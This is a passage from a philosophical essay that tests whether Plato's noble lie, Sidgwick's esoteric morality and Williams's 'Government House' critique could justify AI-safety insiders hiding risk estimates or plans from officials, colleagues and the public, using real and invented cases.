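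Socrates then restricts who may lie. At 389b–d in Plato's *Republic*, he says that falsehood is useful to human beings only as a medicine, so only doctors should handle it. Likewise, only the rulers may lie, to enemies or to citizens, for the city's benefit. He adds that a private citizen who lies to the rulers does something worse than a patient who misleads his doctor, or a sailor who misleads the captain about the state of the ship and crew. A ruler should punish anyone else he catches lying.

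This is very awkward for the adviser. In Plato's scheme, the minister she works for is the captain, and she is a sailor who knows the ship is leaking but talks to him about something else. Her expertise doesn't give her the permission to lie that the doctor has in Plato's analogy, because Socrates would punish even a real doctor for lying. He would also punish a prophet, the closest figure in Homer to a forecaster.

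She could reply that the rulers may lie only because they know more than everybody else. In Plato's city the people who know also rule, so he doesn't have to say whether permission to lie comes with the knowledge or with the office. If it comes with the knowledge, then she may lie and the minister may not, just as Plato lets doctors but not laymen handle medicine.

In Book 6 of *The Republic of Plato* (Benjamin Jowett's translation), Plato considers what knowledgeable people should do when somebody else is in charge. Socrates describes a ship whose owner is strong but a little deaf and short-sighted (488). The sailors have never learned navigation but quarrel over who should steer, and some of them drug the owner to get control. The one man who can navigate takes no part, and they call him a useless stargazer. Socrates says it isn't natural for a navigator to beg the sailors to let him command,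 and later that a philosopher in a badly governed city keeps quiet and minds his own business, like a man sheltering from a storm behind a wall (496d). So Plato allows people who know better to withdraw from politics and say nothing. That might excuse an AI researcher who never talks to officials, but it doesn't excuse one who misleads a minister.

### Brothers born from the earth

At 414b Socrates asks whether he and Glaucon could contrive one noble lie that would persuade the rulers above all, or failing that the rest of the city. He is embarrassed to tell the story, and Glaucon has to coax it out of him. The citizens must believe that their upbringing and education were a kind of dream, and that all that time they were really under the ground, where the earth was forming them along with their weapons and tools. When they were finished, the earth, their mother, sent them up to the surface.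 So they must defend the land as they would a mother, and think of one another as brothers.

Glaucon says Socrates had good reason to be ashamed of this, but Socrates asks him to hear the rest. The god who made the citizens mixed gold into those who are fit to rule, silver into the auxiliaries, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Children usually have the same metal as their parents, but since everyone is related, a golden parent sometimes has a silver child and a silver parent a golden one. The god therefore commands the rulers, above all, to watch which metal each child has. If a ruler's own child is bronze or iron, he must send it down to the farmers or craftsmen without pity. If a farmer's child is gold or silver, the rulers must promote it. The story ends with an oracle that the city will perish when it is guarded by someone of iron or bronze.

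Most people translate the Greek word *gennaion* as "noble", but the translation is disputed. Rowett (2015), in *Why the Philosopher Kings will believe the Noble Lie*, says it literally means "well-born", which may be a joke about a story in which every citizen has the same distinguished mother. Malcolm Schofield, a historian of ancient philosophy, translates it as "grand" in *The Noble Lie* (2007). He quotes a note by G. R. F. Ferrari, who says that the lie is grand or noble because of its civic purpose, but that *gennaion* can also be used colloquially to mean a massive, no-doubt-about-it lie, like the "grand" in "grand larceny". Jowett translates the phrase as "royal lie", and the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought the lie was disgraceful, translates it as "lordly lie".

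Translators also disagree about the noun, *pseudos*, which can mean any falsehood, deliberate or not. The Kenyon Review's *What Is a Noble Lie* (2007) quotes a version with "noble falsehood", and the classicist Francis Cornford preferred a "bold flight of invention". Schofield thinks "lie" is exactly right. The context supports him. Socrates introduces the story as one of the useful falsehoods he mentioned earlier, which included lies told to enemies and madmen. He is also embarrassed to tell it, which would be odd if it were only a flight of invention.

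The meaning of the adjective, *gennaion*, is much less certain. Plato may have meant only that the lie was a big one, so the word is weak evidence that he thought lying could be noble. The story's stated purpose is safer evidence, since Socrates says it is meant to make the citizens care more for the city and for one another.

### Do the rulers believe it?

Modern summaries often say that the rulers know the myth is false. In a 2010 paper defending esoteric morality, the utilitarian philosophers Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek say that ordinary people will grow up believing in the three metals and "only the philosopher-rulers will know that this is really a myth". The economist Bryan Caplan quotes them on his blog, Bet On It. Barney describes a similar view as the closest thing to a standard interpretation. On that view, the myth is for the lowest class, who need a story because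 they can't follow the real arguments for letting philosophers rule.

Socrates wants the rulers to believe the noble lie too. At 414c he hopes to persuade the rulers above all, and the rest of the city only if that fails. At 414d he says he will try to persuade the rulers and soldiers first, then everyone else. The god's chief command is also addressed to the rulers, which would be odd if the story were meant to keep farmers in their place. Popper, himself a critic of Plato, recognized this and corrected Richard Crossman, another critic, for supposing that the lies were for the masses and the rulers would be fully enlightened.

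Singer and de Lazari-Radek are partly right, though. Socrates and Glaucon, who are founding the city, know that the story is false because they have just made it up. When Socrates asks at 415c whether people could be made to believe it, Glaucon says the first generation couldn't, but their sons and later generations could. So the first rulers may well have to teach a story they don't believe. Plato hopes that after that everyone in the city, including the rulers, will believe it.

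If the rulers believe the myth, the founders lied but the rulers are only passing on a mistake when they teach it. Rowett thinks this makes a large moral difference, because rulers who impose an ideology they don't believe rule by deception, while rulers who share the ideology with their people rule by common ideals. Believing the myth also constrains the rulers. A ruler who thought the metals were nonsense might quietly keep his dull son in the ruling class, but one who believes in the oracle thinks this would destroy the city.

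Popper thought it was worse for the rulers to believe the lie too. He thought Plato wanted this to strengthen the lie's effect, and was prepared to sacrifice even the rulers' privilege of knowing the truth. Popper has a point, because people who know that a story is false may notice when it starts to do harm and drop it, but nobody can do that once they all believe it.

Rowett argues that an educated ruler could believe that he came out of the ground fully armed, because the "birth" in the story is the moment when a young person leaves school and becomes an adult citizen, at about 18 or 20. The time underground stands for education. She connects it with Plato's image, in Book 7, of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows until somebody drags one of them up into the light. The philosophers will have made that journey, so they will see that the myth is a metaphorically true description of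 their youth. She admits that on this reading the lie may not be a lie.

Rowett's solution is ingenious, but it brings back some of the gap between rulers and ruled, because the rulers see why the story is true while ordinary citizens simply believe it. Barney doubts that the whole story is true even as a metaphor. The citizens of the new city are not brothers by nature, but feel like brothers because of their upbringing, including the myth itself. She suspects that the guardians' attitude is somewhere between full belief and playing along, which is probably how many people believe the founding stories of their own countries.

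### The rigged lottery

The second deception comes at 459c–460a. Socrates wants to breed guardians as people breed hunting dogs, with the best men and women having children together as often as possible and the worst as seldom as possible. Because the guardians might rebel if they knew this, the rulers pair them by rigged lots at marriage festivals, so that the inferior man "may blame chance and not the rulers", as Brewminate quotes the passage. Socrates again calls such lies medicine, and says that a strong dose needs a bolder doctor.

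Rowett calls the rigged lottery genuine lying, because the rulers know something that the people affected must not know. Nobody hopes that the rulers will believe in the lottery, since they have to fix it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek's description of rulers who know the secret therefore fits the lottery much better than the myth. Plato also aims the lottery at a different group, the other guardians, who have had the same education as the rulers, share their barracks and risk their lives for the same city. It doesn't involve the farmers. So anyone who wants a precedent in Plato for deceiving colleagues has to use the lottery.

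### Popper and the defenders

Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) is a fierce attack on Plato's politics. According to Klosko (1996), in *Popper's Plato*, Popper decided to write it on the day in 1938 when he heard that the Nazis had invaded Austria, and he regarded it as his war effort. He thought Plato had betrayed his teacher, because the real Socrates was wise in knowing how little he knew, while Plato's philosopher-king possesses the truth and may lie to everybody else. Popper especially criticized the phrase "for the benefit of the city", which he thought allowed the interest of the state to override everything, including the philosopher's love of truth.

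He also called the noble lie a "Myth of Blood and Soil", after the Nazi slogan, and argued that the metals are hereditary racial characteristics. He conceded that Socrates lets gold children rise from the lower classes, but claimed that Plato later withdrew this, so that in practice the rulers could demote children but never promote them.

Klosko checked the passages that Popper cited to show that Plato withdrew the rule, and found no withdrawal in them. One is about the importance of keeping unqualified people out of the ruling class, which is part of that rule. Popper also doesn't mention that Plato makes the rule the rulers' first duty and repeats the promise of promotion in Book 4, at 423c–d. When a critic objected at length, Popper replied that opinions could differ and that even modern totalitarians had allowed exceptions. But a state that wanted racial purity would not make finding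 the exceptions its rulers' most important job.

Klosko still thinks Popper was right about a lot. Plato's rulers control the schools, the weapons and every political office, and nobody outside their class can check them. Plato believed ability mostly runs in families and wanted to breed for it. Klosko accepts that this makes Plato a racist in some sense, though not the sense Popper had in mind.

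Defenders of the myth emphasise its purpose. Schofield calls it the city's charter myth, a story about who the citizens are. In his 2023 chapter, also called *The Noble Lie*, he argues that it should make them love the city as they love their family, rather than look after it out of self-interest. The rulers need this most, because they are philosophers and would rather be doing philosophy. Schofield thinks a sense of belonging, rather than their knowledge of eternal truths, persuades them to take their turn at governing. Kawashima (2021), in *Persuasion and Agreement*, takes the myth to be about educating ordinary citizens so that all the classes can agree. Barney and Rowett both emphasise promotion between classes. Barney thinks the rulers will find it extremely hard not to favour their own children, and that the myth is meant to stop them.

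The defenders make the stronger case about the myth. Socrates says it is meant to make people care for each other, and its harshest command is addressed to the rulers. But a good purpose doesn't make the story true, and Schofield doesn't claim it does. Popper is right that it begins as a fraud and that Plato reserves lying for people whom nobody else can hold to account. The defence also doesn't justify the lottery, which has no message of brotherhood and doesn't benefit the man who keeps drawing the wrong lot.

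Plato expected even wise rulers to make mistakes eventually. In Book 8 (546), they miscalculate the proper times for breeding. Worse guardians then take over and fail to tell gold from bronze, and the city begins to decay.

### Would Plato let an insider lie?

Together, these passages contain something like a set of conditions for lying, though Plato never lists them in one place. The liar must hold a recognised office, have passed a long training, own next to nothing, and lie for the good of the people she governs. If the lie is a founding myth, she should ideally believe it herself. Meeting all these conditions wouldn't answer Popper, but the insiders who hide their aims or fears can hardly claim Plato's support if they don't meet them.

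Most of these cases fail the first condition. The fictional adviser holds a post, but the minister she is misleading has the power to govern. When Ilya Sutskever wrote his 2016 email about openness and recruitment, he had some authority over the people OpenAI hired but none over the public. The people in Washington who asked friends to play down their connections had no authority over those friends. A few AI safety insiders do hold public office, and an official who reassured the public while privately expecting disaster would be a closer match for Plato's ruler. But unlike Plato's citizens, voters can remove his government, and they need to know what he thinks in order to do it.

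Insiders compare better with Plato's rulers on years of training than one might expect. Sutskever had spent much of his adult life studying AI. But the training Plato describes at 412d–414a is mainly a test of loyalty. The founders watch future rulers from childhood to see whether anything can shake their conviction that they must do what is best for the city. They test them with hard work, pain, fear and pleasure, and only those who pass at every age may rule. An AI company that hires a scientist wants to know whether he can do the research. The adviser has probably passed plenty of examinations, but none of them showed whether she would tell a powerful man something he didn't want to hear. Her meeting with the minister tested that, so her friends should ask how she did.

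Plato's strictest condition is about money. At 416d–417b, the guardians live together like soldiers in a camp, own nothing beyond bare necessities, and have no house or storeroom that others can't enter. The citizens pay them only enough to live on for the year. The guardians alone may not touch gold or silver, since they have the divine kind in their souls. Socrates says that if they ever acquire land, houses or money of their own, they will become the citizens' enemies and tyrants instead of their allies.

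Plato deals with the problem of telling a selfless adviser from a selfish one by making sure that his rulers have nothing to gain. The citizens then don't need to guess at their rulers' motives.

An employee or founder who owns shares in an AI company fails this condition. He may be sincere, but playing down the risk may raise the value of his shares, and playing it up may help to slow down a competitor. Elon Musk's signature on the 2023 pause letter is open to that second suspicion. Giving the shares away would help. Promising to give them away later would help less, because the owner would still want the price to go up. Sutskever's email does better on this condition because OpenAI was a non-profit in 2016 and had no shareholders, though Socrates would have objected to his salary, as he would to a salary at any laboratory. The adviser fails if her consultancy has AI companies among its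 clients.

Plato asks people to live in a barracks only if they also want to be allowed to lie. His standard can therefore be fair even if no modern official could meet it, because officials who find it too strict can keep their houses and tell the truth.

The cases differ in whether the lie is for the good of the people who hear it. The adviser means well by the minister, who will survive if everyone else does. Sutskever's case is mixed, since he wanted openness at the time to help OpenAI recruit and less openness later for everyone's safety. If he didn't tell the recruits that the policy was temporary, he used them for a purpose he thought was good, as Plato's rulers use the man who keeps losing the lottery. Plato would probably accept that, since "the good of the city" is broad enough to cover it. Popper objected to the phrase because it is so broad, and an insider who substitutes "the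 good of humanity" makes it broader.

The Washington friends come out worst in this comparison. If they did get one another into policy jobs, as Oliver Habryka heard, an unsuccessful applicant might well have blamed bad luck or a stronger candidate, as the loser in Plato's lottery blames chance. The friends may have been the best people for the jobs. But the god in the noble lie commands rulers above all not to favour their own, and to promote a stranger's child over theirs if it has the better metal. People who hide their friendships stop anyone else from checking whether they have favoured their own. So the friends can't appeal to the noble lie, which Plato invented to prevent such behaviour.

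The last condition is Plato's hope that the rulers will believe the story themselves. Of everything insiders have said, OpenAI's commitment to openness most resembles a founding myth. It was in the name, and it told people what sort of organisation they were joining and why they should care about it. But Sutskever and Musk privately didn't expect it to last, so founders doubted the story before recruits heard it. The adviser doesn't believe that fraud is the main thing to worry about. The man who recruited for the secret AI research programme comes closer to meeting the condition, since he apparently believed what he was passing on, but he knew too little for his sincerity to help anyone he approached.

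An insider who has slowly talked herself into the milder story also passes this test, and her friends may find that reassuring, since she is no longer lying. But Plato's founders deliberately chose a story that required sacrifices from the people who would be in power, who might have to send their own children to work on a farm. She adopted hers because people in meetings liked it, and she has never had to give up anything for it.

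## Compare the concealment with Sidgwick's esoteric morality

In Plato's city, only office-holders may lie. Henry Sidgwick's argument has no such limit, which makes it more useful to an adviser who governs nobody. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick asks when a utilitarian may break the moral rules that other people accept. He thought secrecy could sometimes make an act right, whoever did it, if the act then did more good than any alternative. The central passage is on pages 489–490 of the seventh edition (1907).

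### Exceptions that nobody copies

Sidgwick agrees with common sense that people are generally happier when everyone tells the truth, keeps promises and obeys the law. He then considers exceptions that anyone could defend openly, such as lying when someone asks how you voted in a secret ballot. Lying is usually bad because it misleads the hearer and makes people trust each other less. But here it is useful to mislead the questioner, and if people stop believing what anyone says about his vote, that helps keep the ballot secret. These reasons apply to every voter, so a utilitarian who lies about his vote is following a slightly more complicated rule that he would like everyone to follow.

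But there are also exceptions that a person would not want everyone to make. A bridge that may collapse under an army can still carry a single traveller. A sensible doctor may recommend an occasional lapse from a diet. Similarly, a community may need almost everyone to keep a rule and still be better off if a few people sometimes break it.

Kant would object that a right act must follow a principle one could want everybody to act on. Sidgwick replies that the principle can include the belief that few people will do the same. In his chapter on truthfulness, he requires anyone acting on such a principle to know that other people don't generally accept it, and to have a reasoned conviction that the act won't do much to make them accept it. Anybody who meets both conditions may act on the principle. But if many people start doing so, none of them can still believe that it is rare, so none of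 them may do it.

Sidgwick's example is celibacy. If everyone chose it, humanity would die out, which he calls the greatest crime a utilitarian could conceive. But nobody blames a bachelor, because plenty of other people want children. Lying differs from celibacy because people would still want to marry if everyone agreed that staying single is fine, but would stop minding lies if everyone agreed that people may lie when they like. So a utilitarian who tells a lie of this kind depends on other people continuing to think it wrong. Sidgwick accepts this, but says a conscientious person could very rarely be sure enough that his act would do no harm.

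Sidgwick then says that whether an act is right can depend on who will find out about it. It may be right to do something and recommend it in private when it would be wrong to recommend it openly. It may be right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. If perfect secrecy can reasonably be expected, it may be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend even to one friend.

Sidgwick admits that most people would reject all this, and he wants them to keep doing so. He reasons that social disapproval can only discourage wrongdoing that people know about, and that people who hide what they do tend to lose the habit of telling the truth. He concludes that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

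### The aunt's tomb

Promises are a good test because common sense is especially firm about them. Sidgwick thought the duty to keep them was simpler and more certain than the other moral rules he had examined. Suppose Tom promises his dying aunt to spend her savings on a marble tomb. After she dies, he gives the money to a hospital instead, which produces 10 more units of well-being than the tomb would have. But if the village finds out, 100 people who were relying on similar promises from their own relatives will each lose 1 unit of well-being from worry.

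Tom's act does 10 units of good. If everyone knows about it, it also does 100 units of harm, so it is wrong. If nobody ever knows, it does no harm, so it is right. If the village might find out, Tom should break the promise only if the chance of that is below 10%.

Suppose Tom puts the chance of discovery at 2%, so that his expected gain is 10 − 2 = 8 units. He wonders whether to advise a friend who made a similar promise to break it too. Together they would gain 20 units, but the friend talks too much, and Tom thinks the chance of discovery would rise to 25%. The expected result is 20 − 25 = −5 units. Tom should therefore break his own promise and keep quiet about it even to his friend, as Sidgwick says.

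Now suppose the village never learns about the tomb, but Tom remarks at dinner that he would break a deathbed promise if he were sure of getting away with it. His relatives then have reason to doubt his promises, and perhaps those of anyone who agreed. They lose trust without discovering any broken promise, so Tom has to hide his opinion as well as his act.

These sums leave out a harm that Tom would suffer even if he never told anyone. Just before this passage, Sidgwick lists the disadvantages of breaking accepted rules. He says that it is easier to weaken a rule than to establish a better one, that breaking one rule encourages people to neglect others, and that the person who breaks it may weaken the habits that help him behave well. If Tom becomes a little less reliable for the rest of his life, and that does more than 10 units of harm, he should buy the tomb even if nobody would ever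 know.

Someone who thinks Tom owes his aunt the tomb regardless of the consequences will reject the whole calculation. Sidgwick's argument is no reply to this objection, because it only shows what follows if consequences are all that matter.

### Theories that tell people to believe something else

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the related problem of self-effacing theories, which require everyone to believe some other theory. If people who tried to do the most good always did harm, because they calculated badly or got tired, utilitarianism would require everyone, including utilitarians, to stop believing in it. Sebo (2023), in *Esoteric Altruism*, imagines burning every book by the utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, then convincing everyone, oneself included, that the Ten Commandments are the correct moral theory.

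If this worked, nobody would still know the truth. An esoteric morality, by contrast, needs some people who know it and others who don't. The villagers mustn't know why Tom is breaking the promise, but Tom has to know, because he would buy the tomb if he came to believe that promises must always be kept.

*Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston, 2013), which defends esoteric morality, opens with a quotation from Parfit, who thought it natural to want the best theory not to be self-effacing. But what it is useful to believe may differ from what is true. A patient may recover faster if he overestimates his chances, but that doesn't change what his chances were. A reviewer of Parfit's book in The New York Review of Books similarly conceded that it makes us uneasy when theories defeat their own aims, but that this "does not by itself show these theories to be mistaken".

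People sometimes confuse both ideas with using simple rules of thumb, but a rule of thumb doesn't need to be secret. Sebo points out that a football player does better to rely on training and habit than to work out how each pass affects his chance of winning the World Cup, even though winning is the reason for the habits. The habits work just as well if he explains this to everyone, including his opponents. Similarly, an adviser who follows the rule "always tell the minister the worst" can explain her reasons to the minister and go on following it. Tom's exception, by contrast, stops being right when the village learns of it.

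### The surgeon who would get away with it

The best-known modern defence of Sidgwick is de Lazari-Radek and Singer's *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), which replies to Bernard Williams's charge of "Government House utilitarianism", among others. They accept that some acts are right only if virtually nobody knows about them, that some people know better than others what is right, and that different people may need different moral instructions. They also accept that consequentialists may have to discourage others from becoming consequentialists, and perhaps shouldn't say so openly. Hooker, though he has a different idea of morality, agrees in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that most of this follows from ordinary consequentialism.

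Their hardest case is a surgeon about to perform a delicate brain operation. Her patient would probably recover, but his organs could save four other people in the hospital. If he died on the table, nobody would suspect her. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that she would be right to kill him. They say the killing seems monstrous because it is one of the rare acts that are right only if the agent can expect perfect secrecy, and because nobody should recommend it to others.

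This explains why a consequentialist might want us to feel horror at the surgeon. But we would feel the same horror if killing the patient were simply wrong, so the explanation gives a critic no reason to change her mind. The story also assumes that the surgeon knows she will get away with it. A real surgeon would have to trust her own guess after she had already persuaded herself to kill a patient.

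The two philosophers are much less keen on secrecy outside such cases. They say consequentialists should generally support openness because people benefit from a shared moral code and from discussing it openly, elitism is dangerous, moral education is public, and we ought to respect people's preferences. They add that in some circumstances all of us could be among the people who can't, or perhaps shouldn't, think critically about morality. An insider who cites their paper to defend her own secrecy should first consider whether she is in such circumstances.

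### Ten per cent

In his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", Peter Singer argued that we ought to prevent suffering whenever we can do so without "sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". For well-off people, this means giving away most of what they spend on luxuries. After a debate with Singer, the economist Bryan Caplan noticed that Singer seemed to be asking people to give only about 10% of their income and hadn't explained why. Caplan suspected a noble lie, in which a utilitarian publicly understates what his theory requires because the truth would put people off.

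A reader then sent Caplan the 2010 paper. In it, de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that people who hear they must give away everything they can spare may become cynical and forget about ethics altogether, so asking for 10% might do more good. Caplan now thought it "all but certain" that Singer was pretending to be moderate.

The podcaster Joe Walker put this to Singer in an interview. Singer said that if a 10% standard raises more money than a stricter one, promoting it is an example of esoteric morality. But if someone asked why she shouldn't give 20% or 40%, he would tell her that the 10% was meant for general acceptance and that she should give more if she was prepared to. He also said he hadn't endorsed the 10% figure for years. His book *The Life You Can Save* has a sliding scale that rises to a third of income for the highest earners, and he thinks the very rich should give more than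 that.

Caplan is right that Singer asks the public for less than he thinks best, but Singer has said so in print. *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, a set of extracts, includes a passage from his *One World* (2002) saying that if a less demanding morality would have better consequences, we ought to advocate it. He cites Sidgwick in support. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009) he tells readers that we should publicly advocate the level of giving that raises the most money, though we might hold ourselves to a higher one. A donor who learns why he chose a modest figure can still give that amount or more, so despite Singer's own description, the figure works more like a rule of thumb than like Tom's secret.

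Singer told Walker that he was relying on him not to put this discussion at the start of the programme. He was happy to explain himself to listeners who had followed a long philosophical conversation, but preferred that casual listeners not hear it first. This is a mild version of teaching different things to different people. It also has the same weakness as the promise, common in AI policy, to answer honestly if asked, because someone who gives 10% and feels she has done enough has no reason to ask.

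Caplan's suspicion is also hard to remove. Singer has written that deception is sometimes right and that this opinion is best kept quiet, so he can't reassure people merely by saying that he isn't deceiving them now, because he would say the same if he were. He can at least point to his books. An insider known to think that misleading officials is justified when survival is at stake would have the same difficulty, and usually has no comparable publications to point to.

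### Sidgwick gives up his fellowship

As a young man, Sidgwick held a Cambridge fellowship that required him to swear belief in the Thirty-Nine Articles, the official doctrines of the Church of England. He became uncertain about them, and could usefully have kept that secret. According to Schultz, in *A More Reasonable Ghost*, he struggled with his conscience for much of the 1860s and then resigned because he felt guilty.

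The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* dates the resignation to 1869 and says it helped inspire the successful opposition to such requirements. Sidgwick regained a full fellowship in 1885. He remarked that last time he had sworn to "drive away strange doctrine", while this time he only had to promise to return any college property when he left.

Someone reasoning like Tom would have stayed. Nobody could see what Sidgwick believed, and he could have gone on doing good as a teacher. But he also benefited from keeping quiet, and he was wary of that. He later wrote that a person who defies public opinion gives strong proof of his convictions, but that if he also gains by it, people will almost certainly think him selfish. By resigning, Sidgwick gave up something he wanted, so nobody could easily accuse him of selfishness.

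His resignation doesn't show that he rejected his own doctrine. He resigned five years before he first published it, and he might have found it expedient to be honest. He also kept the post for some years while he made up his mind. In the 1890s he returned to the subject, publishing essays on religious conformity and on how truthful clergymen should be.

An AI company employee who privately thinks its products could kill everyone, but helps to write reassuring statements, is in much the same position as Sidgwick before 1869. She can argue that she does more good by staying, and she may be right, since leaving would end whatever influence she has. But Sidgwick's influence grew after he resigned, partly because people knew why he had done it. One case can't show what usually happens, but this one is useful for someone who is sure that candor would achieve nothing.

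### Hiding a number instead of a principle

Sidgwick mostly discusses hiding moral principles, whereas AI insiders mostly hide estimates and plans. Examples are the adviser's one-in-five estimate, the wish for a halt that Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour describe, and Ilya Sutskever's expectation that OpenAI's openness wouldn't last.

Sidgwick does discuss hiding facts in an earlier section of his chapter on truthfulness, though. He notes that most people would lie to an invalid if the truth might cause a dangerous shock, and that everyone tells children fictions. He says that once we allow any benevolent deception, we can only decide each case by weighing its benefits against the damage to people's trust in one another. The adviser could compare the minister to the invalid, but an invalid often can't act on bad news, while the minister is one of the few people who can.

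Sidgwick also describes people who think they must never state a falsehood but may "turn a question aside" or put the questioner on a false scent. Others, he says, think that if we are going to deceive someone, it is mere formalism to care how. Sidgwick doesn't settle the disagreement, so the adviser can't cite him to show that her list of true dangers was better than a lie. She would have to show that the list did less damage to trust than a lie would have.

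Some philosophers who apply Sidgwick's doctrine to public policy refuse to use it to justify deceiving people about facts. Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, worry that one person's emissions may make no difference to the harm done by climate change. If so, consequentialists can't honestly tell people that driving for pleasure is wrong. They propose that consequentialists promote principles they don't themselves hold, such as a duty to cut one's emissions whether or not it helps, and avoid criticising other people's useful principles. But they would never conceal, disguise or exaggerate climate facts, because that might damage public trust in science.

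That would rule out most of what AI insiders are accused of, but the line is hard to keep to. Voiron and Puumala also want to exaggerate some principles, and one of their examples is an estimate that the average American causes great suffering or death to two future people. They are persuaded by the criticism that such estimates treat a harm spread among many emitters as if each person caused a share of it alone. But how much harm each person causes is at least partly a matter of fact.

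### "Right for me if nobody knows"

Although the adviser hides a number, her reasoning is close to Tom's. She doesn't want all advisers to hide their worst fears from ministers, because then ministers would never hear of them and would eventually stop trusting advisers. But she thinks it is acceptable for her to do so this once, because it will secure a useful law and nobody will know.

Sidgwick would ask how the adviser knows that others aren't concealing their views too. Suppose ten people who advise the minister all think there is a one in five chance that AI will kill everyone. If one of them keeps quiet, the minister can still hear it from the other nine. If all ten reason as she does, he hears it from nobody, and each of them thinks she is the exception. The adviser can't easily find out whether the others are keeping quiet, because they would be hiding their views from her as well.

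Accounts of AI policy by Eli Tyre and others suggest that she is not the only insider concealing her views. The accounts may be exaggerated, but Sidgwick requires a reasoned conviction that few others are doing the same, and someone who has heard these accounts can hardly have that conviction. The more accurate Leahy and Alfour's accusation is, the less any of the people they accuse can use Sidgwick's defence.

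They could reply that they aren't claiming a private exception. Perhaps everyone in their position should talk about bioweapons first, because officials laugh at the idea of AI takeover. That would be a general rule, like the voter's rule about lying to people who ask how he voted. But the voter's rule still protects the ballot when everyone knows about it. If an official knows that advisers mention the danger they fear most only when they think he is ready to hear it, he will want to know what they have left out.

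Some of the other cases depend more heavily on secrecy. If, as Oliver Habryka heard, friends in Washington helped one another into policy jobs and hid the connection, doing so openly would have been much harder. Sidgwick discusses professions and social groups that privately relax a moral rule while the rest of society still believes in it. He thinks an enlightened utilitarian will usually either defend the exception openly or try to get the group to obey the ordinary rule. Usually he will do the second, because such groups have mostly relaxed the rule for their members' convenience rather than for everyone's good.

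Sutskever's case is a weaker match. Recruits who knew that OpenAI would stop sharing its research might have joined anyway, out of interest in the work or concern about the danger. If so, he gained nothing by secrecy and could have told them. If many would have refused, his recruitment plan did depend on their not knowing, and they had more reason to complain.

Sidgwick's argument is weakest as an excuse for deceiving colleagues. He says that in a community of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify telling a lie that they wouldn't want others in their position to tell, because they would have no reason to expect the others to behave differently. Singer made a related point in reply to Walker, who had suggested that trust would fall as consequentialists became more common. Singer agreed that it might at first, but thought it would recover once nearly everyone was a utilitarian. A utilitarian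 might not turn up as promised, but you could trust him to do the most good, and to phone if he had to drive someone to hospital instead.

AI safety overlaps with effective altruism, which is far from being a community of utilitarians but closer to one than the general public is. Sebo cites a 2019 survey in which a high percentage of effective altruists endorsed utilitarianism or other consequentialist theories. If the adviser secretly plans to trade away her colleagues' favourite policy for the greater good, many of them can follow the same reasoning and may be planning to trade away hers, so she ought to talk to them.

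### How much secrecy can a movement bear?

Sebo treats effective altruism as a practical project rather than a moral theory. Utilitarians can accept that their theory might be true even if nobody should believe it, but a project is pointless if nobody should take part in it. Sebo therefore asks how esoteric effective altruism is.

He sees no problem with pursuing an aim indirectly, as the football player does. But he says that if members hardly ever thought about doing the most good, the group would be like a club that looks at planets through telescopes and calls itself the string theory club. Outsiders might feel misled about what they were joining. Mollie Gleiberman makes a similar complaint about how effective altruism presents itself to newcomers.

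It would be worse if the project depended on systematic deception. Suppose a few people can pursue the most good responsibly, but most would do harm by trying, because they would calculate badly and ignore other people's rights. The responsible few might then have to keep the whole project secret or even denounce it in public. Sebo points out that they would risk exposure, spend effort keeping up the pretence, and recruit fewer people. The worst case would be a project whose members also had to deceive themselves, because nobody could be trusted with its aim.

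Sebo's own hypothesis is that effective altruism needs moderate amounts of indirect reasoning, deception and self-deception, and that this is not particularly problematic. The question is empirical, and he doesn't try to settle it. He accepts, for example, keeping information about AI or biosecurity secret when making it public would be a clear security threat. Effective altruists may also need to be careful about when and how they promote ideas that people could misuse, such as giving great weight to future generations.

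The adviser can't use the security example to justify hiding her estimate. A scientist who refuses to publish instructions for making a dangerous virus can say openly that she is withholding them, and most people will be glad. But the adviser's estimate of one in five wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. She might reply that it is dangerous in another way, because a minister who hears how powerful AI could become may want his own country to build it first. That would be a serious reason for caution if she believed it, but she actually hid the estimate because he would think her a crank.

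Sebo also doubts that careful weighing of harms and benefits could be unreliable for every purpose except showing that it is unreliable. The adviser has a similar difficulty because she expects the minister to misjudge her estimate but trusts her own judgment of the minister.

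## Ask who decides and who bears the risk

Sidgwick lets the person keeping a secret judge for herself whether it does more good than harm. Several philosophers object that this isn't hers alone to decide, because other people have to live with the result. The strength of this objection depends on what she hides and from whom, as the examples of two invented researchers at the same AI company show.

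Ruth helps train her company's models and thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone. When friends or reporters ask about her work, she says that the company takes safety very seriously, which is true, and doesn't mention the 20%. She fears that a public outcry would close the company and leave the field to a more reckless rival.

Owen has recruited three colleagues to a two-year project testing whether the models can safely run a chemistry laboratory. He told them the results would help get the next model released. In fact, he plans to give the results to a regulator and ask it to block the release.

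### The governor's residence

The influential moral philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006). His main target was utilitarianism, and in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) he discussed what Sidgwick had said about secrecy.

Sidgwick argued that utilitarians can value truthfulness, loyalty and a special love for one's own children because these traits make the world happier. He also thought that people mostly do better if they don't see the traits this way. Williams asks who should then hold the theory and who should live by the traits. He says Sidgwick's answer was to divide people into two classes. A few theorists could be trusted with the real justification, and everybody else would tell the truth and love their children without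 thinking about why this was useful.

Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residence of the governor in many British colonies. He thought the name suited utilitarianism's colonial connections. John Stuart Mill, for example, worked for the East India Company for 35 years while it ruled much of India. Such a governor might keep up a local custom because it prevented riots, while the people who followed it thought it was sacred.

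This complaint is political because the governor's subjects can't argue with his reason for the rules when they don't know what it is. Williams says such a governor is indifferent to social transparency, which is roughly the hope that a society's institutions don't depend on its members misunderstanding them. He also thinks Sidgwick was deluded about what the elite would be like. He adds that the outlook is probably more successful now in practice than in print, and that its supporters presumably don't regret this.

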